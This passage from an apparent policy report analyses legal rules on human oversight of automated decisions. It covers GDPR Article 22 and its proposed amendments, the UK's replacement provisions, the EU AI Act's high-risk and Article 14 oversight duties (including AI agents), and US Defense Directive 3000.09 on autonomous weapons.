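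The hurried review is the difficult case and probably a common one. The employee has the necessary authority and information, but 97 of every 100 refusals follow the score. That looks like the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA ruling. But a high rate of agreement might only mean that the score is good at identifying people who can't repay. A court would need to know what the employee does in those six minutes. It might also hold that the agency made an automated decision although the bank did not.

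If the bank adopts real human review, Article 22 stops applying, even though the software still influences every case. The rest of the GDPR still applies, and the AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Under the EU's newer consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, borrowers can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if the decision isn't solely automated.

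The bank could also lawfully keep the first design if it obtained the applicant's explicit consent, or showed that automation is necessary for the contract, and then offered a human review to anyone who asked for one. In that case, Article 22 works more as a right of appeal than as a ban, and it helps only the applicants who know about that right and use it.

### The right to an explanation

To contest a refusal, people need to know the reason for it. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled a dispute among lawyers by holding that this means an explanation of the individual result.

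A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy. The company that ran the check, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. When CK tried to have the ruling enforced, the city of Vienna decided that the company had already disclosed enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. She sued again, and the new court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose.

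The CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, in a form the person can understand, however complex the system is. Providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not use either. The CJEU suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

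In the loan example, the bank might tell the applicant that she would have scored 61 if her income had been €300 a month higher. A company can produce such a statement by rerunning a learned model with different inputs, even if nobody fully understands the model. This partly answers the concern, which Bell raised about American agencies, that there are no reasons to give for a learned model's output. The applicant learns what would have changed the outcome, but not whether there was a sensible basis for how the model linked her income to risk. Several other changes might also have raised her score to 60.

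The CJEU also held that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. It ruled that the GDPR did not allow an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

CK's case also shows that the remedy can be slow, and few people would litigate for as long as she did over a €10 phone contract. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court first found in her favour, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

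Regulators can act for many people at once, and some have. In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit and the company did not properly explain why. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for a similar failure. Both authorities penalised the poor explanations, not the automation itself. Italy's authority went further, fining Foodinho, a food delivery company in the Glovo group, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. It found, among other things, that the company lacked safeguards, such as the right to human intervention, for riders it managed by algorithm.

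### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposed text dropped the reference to a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and instead listed the situations in which such decisions are allowed. It also specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision instead. The law firm Steptoe expected the changes to "significantly alter the EU's approach to automated decision-making".

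The sentence about contracts would probably have the larger practical effect. According to the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. A bank can nearly always ask an employee to read an application, so under a strict reading it could hardly ever use the contract exception. A lender that promises an answer within minutes can reasonably reply that the exception must have been meant to cover some cases. But if convenience is enough to make automation necessary, the prohibition hardly restricts companies that deal with customers under contract, and the customers' main remaining protection is the right to request human intervention after the decision.

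EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A list of permitted cases might often lead to the same result, since it implies that everything else is forbidden. But the results could differ in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

The proposal then went to the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The first draft compromise, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dates from February 20. EDRi welcomed it in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Part of the amendment returned in April. According to the Council of the EU's explanatory note on the second draft, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the new text preserves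 the right, the prohibition and the wording of all three exceptions. The Commission's point about contracts remains, but only in a recital.

In a third draft in May, the Council of the EU (2026) confirmed in its recital on Article 22 that a company may automate a decision even if a person could also make it. It added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. That comparison is only between automated methods, so a human reviewer no longer counts as the less intrusive alternative. In the loan example, a bank that relied on the score alone could use the contract exception much more easily.

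The drafts have also disappointed people who wanted more reform. In *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, Barczentewicz (2026) complained that the Council was trimming the statute, expanding the recitals and giving regulators more power to interpret the result. Article 22 is an example. A recital guides interpretation but can't override the article it explains, so regulators and courts would have to decide how much the new sentence changes.

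A separate amendment could affect automated decisions nearly as much. The right to an explanation in CK's case is part of the general right of access to one's data, and the Commission proposed to let companies refuse access requests that people misuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber's drivers had used access requests to defend their rights as workers. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. The Council's May draft replaced the test of purpose with a test of abusive intention, which the company must demonstrate. However, one of the draft's examples of such an intention is a request made to harm a court case, and an employer might try to apply this to a dismissed worker preparing to sue.

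The governments agreed on their common position on October 21, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White wrote the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the institutions could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position. In its *Data Privacy Ranking*, the advocacy site GDPR-OMNIBUS counted more than a thousand amendments proposed by members of the Parliament. The original wording of Article 22 therefore still applied in early December 2026.

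### The British replacement

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. These still cover significant decisions made with no "meaningful human involvement" and put that phrase in the statute, whereas in the EU it comes from guidelines and case law.

The main change is that most such decisions no longer need a special exception. A British bank can refuse the applicant in the loan example based on her score alone, without getting her consent or showing that automation is necessary, as long as it has an ordinary legal basis for using her data. It must tell her about the decision, let her respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks. The old approach still applies mainly to sensitive data. If the bank's software used information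 about her health, the bank would need her explicit consent or a legal ground of substantial public interest.

The practical difference from the EU may be modest for a bank that already offers human review, particularly if the EU adopts something like the Council's recital. It is larger for organisations that have no contract with the people they assess. The Act also lets a minister specify, through regulations that Parliament must approve, what does and doesn't count as meaningful human involvement. These regulations could either exclude or accept hurried reviews like the one in the loan example.

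### Decisions that Article 22 does not reach

Article 22 is part of a law on personal data, so it covers only decisions about an identifiable person. Suppose the bank's directors let a program choose the minimum score, and it raises the minimum from 60 to 65. Thousands of people will be refused loans as a result, but the choice of minimum was not a decision about any one of them. Each can contest their own refusal, and a reviewer may make an exception, but the minimum will still be 65. People in Arkansas had the same difficulty when they appealed cuts to their home care.

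Most public policy also falls outside the article because it doesn't involve decisions about individuals based on their personal data. The article would not apply if a transport ministry let a model set speed limits for trains, or if a grid operator let software decide which districts lose power first in a shortage. Article 22 doesn't protect companies, so a small firm refused a loan by software can't invoke it. Police work comes under a separate EU directive with its own rule on automated decisions, and the GDPR does not cover national security.

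Article 22's requirement of a significant effect applies to each person separately, so a decision that causes small losses to many people can fall outside it. If software set an energy tariff that cost every household an extra €2 a month, hardly anyone could call the effect on them significant, even though the total across ten million households would be €240 million a year.

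## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers many decisions that Article 22 misses, because its main duties apply even when a person takes part in the decision. These duties concern "high-risk" AI systems, which people must be able to oversee during use. The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A benefits office that buys software is a deployer, and an office that builds its own is both. No court has tested these duties, because the EU postponed them in 2026 and the earliest now start in December 2027.

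### How a system becomes high-risk

The high-risk rules apply only to AI systems, meaning software that infers from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that some automated decision-making software falls outside this definition. Robodebt would almost certainly have fallen outside it, because it calculated fortnightly income by dividing a year's income by 26.

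An AI system can then become high-risk in two ways, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*. One is to be a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that an outside body must assess before sale. The other is to have a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. Several of the listed purposes are public functions:

- deciding who qualifies for essential benefits and services, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them
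- ranking emergency calls and dispatching help
- assessing evidence, or a person's risk of reoffending, for the police
- assessing the risk that a traveller poses, and helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications
- helping judges to research the facts and the law and apply the law to a case
- deciding on admission to schools and universities, and marking students' work

Annex III also covers some private decisions, including hiring, consumer credit and the pricing of life and health insurance. The list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it. It does not include drafting regulations, so a European ministry that used Gemini for that purpose, as the US Transportation Department planned to, would not be using a high-risk system. Software that chose which districts lose power in a shortage might be high-risk as a safety component of the electricity supply, although Article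 22 of the GDPR would not apply to it.

Adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that only the system's intended purpose counts. All four loan-decision designs in the previous section would therefore use a high-risk system, even the one with real review, which Article 22 probably does not cover. Human oversight is one of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

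### The exemption for preparatory and narrow tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter, or prepare for a later assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

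The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples from benefits offices of which systems the Commission would treat as exempt and which as high-risk. A chatbot is exempt if it tells a case handler the applicant's age, but high-risk if it answers legal questions about the applicant's case. Software that recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit is high-risk, and so is software that flags possible fraud for a person to investigate. Of the five levels of delegation described at the start, the exemption covers much of level one and almost nothing above it.

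Some exempt tasks could still determine the outcome of a case. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports because the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding. But people use summaries to avoid reading the originals, and a summary that leaves out one diagnosis could lead to a refusal. The exemption therefore depends on careful human checking, but it also removes the duties meant to make such checking possible.

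Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their assessment, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments removed the requirement to summarize their reasons in that database, which will make doubtful exemptions harder for outsiders to spot.

### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

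The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the oversight rule. The first of its five paragraphs requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. This includes risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as normal use. It is arguably foreseeable that a tired official will misuse a system by treating its recommendation as a final decision, in which case the provider has to account for this in the design.

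Under Article 14(3), the amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph contains the main test. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its supervisors to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
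2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The Act's wording on automation bias requires only that the provider enable supervisors to stay aware of it, and a warning on the screen might be enough. Experiments on automated advice can test whether that awareness changes what people do.

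The fifth paragraph adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the most precise oversight rule in the Act, because an inspector could count the reviewers. However, EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, even though a false match could do the most harm in these fields.

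### Article 26: whom the deployer must assign

Providers can't control who operates their systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also tell people if an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

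These duties come close to meaningful human involvement as defined earlier, because the provider must supply the information a reviewer needs and the deployer must assign a competent reviewer who has authority. But neither article mentions time. The EDPS's checklist for EU institutions recommends a maximum workload per shift, whereas Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. A regulator could interpret "necessary support" to include a reasonable caseload, though a deployer would probably dispute that.

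National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Fines for breaching the provider's or deployer's duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined. Anyone can complain to the authorities, but the Act does not give a refused applicant a specific right to sue over poor oversight. The applicant also cannot waive the provider's or deployer's duties by consenting, as is sometimes possible under Article 22 of the GDPR.

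Outside bodies rarely check systems before they go into use. According to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may require an outside body's involvement. Providers of benefits or asylum systems certify their own compliance with Article 14.

### A worked example: two dates in an asylum interview

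Suppose an Afghan woman applies for asylum and gives two interviews through interpreters. In the first, she says she left her town in late March. In the second, she says she left "just after the new year". The asylum office's software compares the transcripts, marks the dates as contradictory and rates the credibility of her account as low. But the dates agree, because the traditional Afghan new year falls around March 20.

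The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* treats software as high-risk if it assesses the plausibility of an applicant's story. The table applies the five abilities in Article 14 to the caseworker who handles the applicant's claim. No regulator has applied the article yet, so the examples of poor design are judgements about how one might.

| Ability | What the caseworker needs here | A design that would probably fail |
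|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | To know that the software is less reliable with interpreted speech and foreign calendars, and to notice if it starts to rate one nationality unusually low | The manual gives only one overall accuracy figure |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A prompt to read both passages before accepting the rating | The rating appears in red above the file, with no caution |
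| Interpret | To see which two statements clashed, in the original language as well as in translation | The screen shows only "low credibility" |
| Disregard or override | To accept her dates and record why | The file will not close until the caseworker accepts the rating |
| Stop | To have the tool switched off if an update makes it misread dates, and continue by hand | Only the vendor can switch it off |

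Even if the provider does all this, oversight can still fail because of how the asylum office works. The caseworker has to know enough about Afghanistan to recognise the mistake, or have someone to ask. A caseworker with 20 minutes for the whole file may never open the transcripts, and one whose manager questions every override may stop making them. The office could then be in breach of Article 26 even though the software satisfies Article 14.

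Neither article would apply to a slightly simpler tool. The Commission would exempt software that highlights word-for-word differences between statements if it does not label them as credibility concerns. The caseworker would see the same two dates side by side and might draw the same wrong conclusion. Interview translation can also be exempt, although a mistranslated sentence could harm an applicant as much as a low rating.

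### Impact assessments and explanations

Article 27, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The same requirement applies to private companies that provide public services and to businesses that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment covers how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it might harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

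This would be a natural time for the asylum office to calculate how many files each caseworker can properly review. The office must then notify the authority of the results but does not need its approval. Since the 2026 amendments, the office can reuse relevant parts of the assessment it already prepares under data protection law, and the Commission's AI Office will supply a questionnaire. This avoids duplicate work, though a questionnaire can also encourage standard answers.

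Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) reproduces the article.

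Article 86 fills a gap left by the GDPR's right to an explanation, which depends on Article 22. If a caseworker reviewed the Afghan woman's file and then refused her claim, Article 86 could still entitle her to learn that the software had rated her account as doubtful and how much that rating affected the decision. She could then explain the calendar in her appeal. Article 86 does not itself give her an appeal or a second reviewer, and other laws can restrict the right.

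### Few decisions that only people may make

The Act regulates how authorities delegate decisions to automated systems but seldom forbids them to do so. One of the Commission's benefits examples is a system that generates the eligibility decision itself. That system is high-risk, so the benefits office may use it if both the office and the provider meet the Act's requirements. Supervisors must be able to override or stop the system, but Article 14 does not require them to approve each decision.

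The Act bans some practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. Most of these bans concern the system's purpose, so they would apply even if a person made every final decision. A rule on facial recognition comes closer to a limit on delegation. When police use facial recognition on recorded footage, they may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match.

The EU AI Act reserves the final decision for human judges only in Recital 61, which accepts that AI can support judges but adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". No article repeats this, and a recital alone creates no duty, so constitutional rights to an independent judge protect a person on trial more firmly. The European Commission lists software that drafts judgments as high-risk, so a court may use it if it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. A judge who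 signed such a draft after a quick look would formally have made the final decision. Carnat, writing on AI in the courts, notes that generative systems can perform a wider variety of tasks than older rule-based ones, with greater autonomy and less scrutiny of their training data.

Other laws still determine whether an authority may automate a decision at all. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* notes that the Act does not directly address the legal basis for automated administrative decisions or the use of AI in discretionary ones. A German agency could therefore buy a system that complied with Article 14 and still break section 35a by letting it make discretionary decisions.

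The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor uses them (text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Because the use must be exclusive, the Act still applies to the police work when an intelligence service shares a surveillance system with the ordinary police. A targeting system that only an army uses is exempt, however little its operators supervise it.

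### The postponement in 2026

The duties for Annex III systems were set to start on August 2, 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, in the AI part of its Digital Omnibus. The member states and the Parliament failed to agree in late April 2026 but reached a deal on May 7, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). The Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29, and the amending law took effect on July 27.

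The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for those connected with regulated products. Legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They left the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86 and the list in Annex III unchanged, but weakened a general duty to train staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The supervisors of high-risk systems will still need training under Article 26.

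The treatment of older systems may matter more than the new dates. If a system is already in use when the duties start, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change, but private companies have no final deadline. A bank could install a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and run it for ten years without having to meet Article 14, as long as the design didn't change significantly. This gives companies a reason to buy early and to avoid redesigning old systems, even where a redesign would improve oversight.

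*EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, notes that the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 did not change, and Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, has no separate date. The right has therefore formally applied since August. But it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a deployer who refused to give an explanation would have a good argument that no system is legally high-risk.

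### What counts as effective oversight

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight without defining it, and sets no minimum review time or error rate that supervisors must achieve. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the Polish legal publication In Principle, criticises the Act for clearly calling for oversight in its aims but being much less clear about what organisations using AI must do. An asylum office that wants to comply can't tell from the text whether 20 minutes a file is enough, and a refused applicant will find it equally hard to show that the review was too short.

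One reply is that a single definition of oversight would not suit every use. An emergency dispatcher has seconds to correct a system and a judge may have weeks, so no fixed review time would suit both. For this reason, the legislators tied oversight to risk, autonomy and context and left the detail to standards and guidance. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on detail that nobody has finished supplying.

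The Commission's draft guidelines cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission was supposed to issue the guidelines by February 2026 but published the draft in May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, though authorities will use them as a starting point. The Commission must also write guidance on the oversight duties themselves. The 2026 amendments extended that task to Article 26 but set no deadline for it.

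European standards organisations are writing a separate standard on human oversight. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on August 7 and took comments until October 7 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). If the Commission officially lists the final version as a harmonised standard, providers who follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standard's definition of adequate oversight would then become the usual one in practice.

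This draft may not settle the hardest questions. According to DIN, it is mainly for organisations that supply AI systems or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector. It could specify that a provider must show the reasons for a rating, but it is unlikely to specify how many files a caseworker in an asylum office can handle. Regulators and courts will probably have to decide that case by case.

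Another concern is that unelected technical committees write the standards, although how much control people should keep over decisions on asylum or benefits is a political question. The public can't easily follow the committees' work either, since DIN sells the oversight draft for €105.20 and up. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, November 27, 2026).

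### Article 14 and AI agents

Article 14 is easiest to apply to a system that produces one output at a time for a person to consider. An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone reviews them. Suppose a benefits office uses an agent to request wage records, write to employers, decide which discrepancies to pursue, update the file and draft the decision. If the agent handles 400 claims a day and takes 30 actions on each, a single supervisor working seven and a half hours would have just over two seconds to review each of its 12,000 actions.

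Some of the five abilities also apply only in part. The supervisor can reverse an entry in a file but can't recall a letter to an employer. Stopping the agent may not produce a safe state either. In its fraud cases, Michigan's system sent claimants a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. If an agent had just sent one to 300 claimants, the deadlines would keep running after it stopped, and the office would need a plan for extending them.

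One defence of Article 14 is that it never requires a person to approve every action, and the duty to match oversight to a system's autonomy lets regulators demand more for agents. The provider could make the agent pause before any refusal or accusation, limit how many letters it sends in an hour, and record why it chose each step. Supervisors could then concentrate on the few actions that seriously affect someone and check a sample of the rest.

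That would work well where one identifiable step causes the harm, but an agent can also determine the result earlier. If it never contacts a claimant's second employer, the supervisor who reviews the draft refusal sees a file that looks complete. To catch the omission, someone would have to check what the agent left out, which takes much longer than reading what it produced.

The draft guidelines would at least prevent providers from dividing an agent into exempt parts. The Commission would assess linked components together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, even if each would be exempt alone. The 2026 amendments added little else about agents. They mention "agentic AI" only under emerging technologies, in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body may examine.

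General-purpose agents raise a further difficulty, because a system's classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. If a company sells an agent for ordinary office work and a benefits office uses it to judge eligibility, the office becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The office must then ensure that the agent meets Article 14, although it did not build the agent and may be unable to see how it works. The original company must normally help by providing documents and technical access. But under the amended text, it need not provide these if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

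## US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The EU AI Act exempts purely military systems, and neither the GDPR nor the White House memo on high-impact AI covers national security. For the US armed forces, the main rule on how far a machine may decide to use force is Directive 3000.09, an internal order that the Defense Department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, but senior officials must approve the more novel kinds before development and again before troops use them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new revision, and a Senate committee voted to write parts of the directive into statute.

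### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies a weapon mainly by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the targets. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines selecting as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets to attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets that an operator has selected. Its software can find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer the missile. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. If the operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, the directive calls the weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. On the five-level scale used earlier, a supervised weapon is at level four, because it fires unless someone objects,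 and an unsupervised one is at level five.

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so an operator who picks it out has selected a target. The definition expressly excludes general types of target, so if the operator tells a missile to attack any tank of a certain model, the software makes the selection and the missile is autonomous.

The 2012 definition, as quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human", but this changes little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. The revision also left out a rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not start selecting their own targets if they lose contact with the operator. A weapon designed to do that would now count as autonomous and face the rules for that class. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a department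 website, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", which seems fair with respect to the definitions.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion may matter most. The department's Maven project, for example, detects objects in images and video so that commanders can locate them. A separate program that recommends targets to headquarters staff would seem to fall outside the directive, even if staff nearly always accept its recommendations. The missile they then fire counts as semi-autonomous because a person formally chose the target.

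### Why the directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and the requirement applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, although people often take it to require such a "human in the loop", a phrase it never uses. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that human judgement over the use of force differs from human control over the weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the task. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding that a weapon is accurate enough, that an area contains no civilians, and that a two-hour search is short enough for the area to stay that way. The weapon may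 then select among the targets it finds.

Other parts of the directive give some content to its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators what it is doing and how to switch functions on and off. Testing must cover realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts. Anyone who orders its use or operates it must follow the law of war. But the directive sets no minimum amount of human judgment, and none of these requirements stops a weapon from attacking someone whom no person has identified.

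### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

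In the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check a preliminary legal review and the plans for testing. By the second review, tests must have shown how the weapon performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The department must also have trained operators, completed a full legal review and set up monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could make it fail.

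A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive goes further than many of the civilian rules in this report, which don't require senior officials to approve a system before it is built.

Four kinds of use do not need these reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act autonomously
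- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at objects, to defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at objects, to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming a radar

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023. The original exemption for defensive weapons covered only places and vehicles with people in them, where a slow response could get them killed. That reason is weaker when the vehicle under attack has no one aboard.

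The military service that wants a weapon must submit it for review, so in practice the service first decides whether a review is necessary. The directive calls for a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, and a working group of officials will advise on request. The EU AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks similarly depends on self-assessment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", if any of the four officials who take part in them requests it. The directive does not define urgency, set an expiry date for a waiver or require anyone to report it to Congress. The 2023 waiver clause omits the 2012 version's express statement that the legal review still applies, though a separate paragraph still requires the services to have the legality of every such weapon reviewed.

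### One loitering munition in three configurations

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area before diving into a target. Suppose the army buys one with a camera and software that recognises vehicles and aircraft, and uses it in three ways.

| Configuration | Class | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the video and picks one truck. The munition then steers itself into that truck. | Semi-autonomous | Neither |
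| The munition picks out and rams uncrewed drones that are attacking a staffed base in a swarm. An operator watches and can call it off. | Operator-supervised autonomous | Neither, because of the exemption for defending bases |
| The munition flies to an area 10 kilometres square and destroys any radar vehicle of a given model. It has no radio link. | Autonomous | Both |

All three uses still require testing and a legal review. The exemption covers only defensive use against objects, so the base-defence munition would need approval if the army sent it to destroy enemy aircraft on the ground or used it against soldiers storming the base. An operator's ability to call off an attack does not by itself remove the need for approval.

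The army could build the same munition for all three uses and change only its settings. If it intended troops to use the search mode at all, the munition would need both reviews, even if operators usually picked the targets themselves. But a weapon's class depends partly on how the department intends to use it. The army might buy a munition whose software could search for targets on its own, and class it as semi-autonomous because no approved mode used that ability. Commanders may not use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without approval. But only an order would prevent troops from using this munition as an autonomous weapon, and an order is easier to change than hardware.

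### Human Rights Watch's criticisms and the case for flexibility

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, criticised the revised text in *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). It objected that the department had never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", and preferred a requirement of "meaningful human control". It pointed out that the directive binds only one department, so the CIA or the border agency could use an autonomous weapon without these reviews. It also criticised the waiver that lets the department skip the reviews in wartime, when it is most likely to want new weapons quickly.

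Paul Scharre, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn have defended the directive's approach, arguing that weapons differ too much for any single rule and that it is better for senior officials to apply a flexible standard to each weapon individually. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the department revised it. Kahn is a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

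Missile defence is the clearest example. A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a ship and travels at 700 metres a second arrives in about 29 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator would have less than three seconds to approve each shot. Requiring a person to approve every target would make the ship's crew less safe and would probably protect nobody else.

Horowitz and Scharre had also examined the rival standard, in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They warned that too demanding a test of control could rule out weapons that armies have used for decades, because people have often fired without knowing exactly what they would hit. They suggested three elements instead: people should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon; they should know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful; and the weapon should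 be well tested, with trained operators. These elements are more specific than the directive's key phrase, and the two sides seem to disagree more about whether to make such requirements binding than about what people should do.

The missile example is convincing, but it supports only part of the directive. The directive already exempts the defence of a ship against incoming missiles from the senior reviews. A munition that searches for vehicles for two hours is different because an operator with a working radio link would often have time to confirm a target. But jamming may break that link, and the enemy could detect its signal, so there are military reasons to let the munition continue alone. Under the directive, three officials decide whether those reasons are good enough.

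"Meaningful" is not obviously more precise than "appropriate". The GDPR's guidelines also rely on "meaningful", and its meaning became clearer partly because Uber had to show a court what its reviewers did. The Pentagon's reviewers don't publish their decisions, so outsiders can't learn what level of judgement they have found appropriate, how often they have refused a weapon, or how many waivers the deputy secretary has granted. Congress should know somewhat more, because its defence act for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Secrecy about a weapon's abilities is often justified, but the department could publish the number of refusals and waivers without revealing those abilities.

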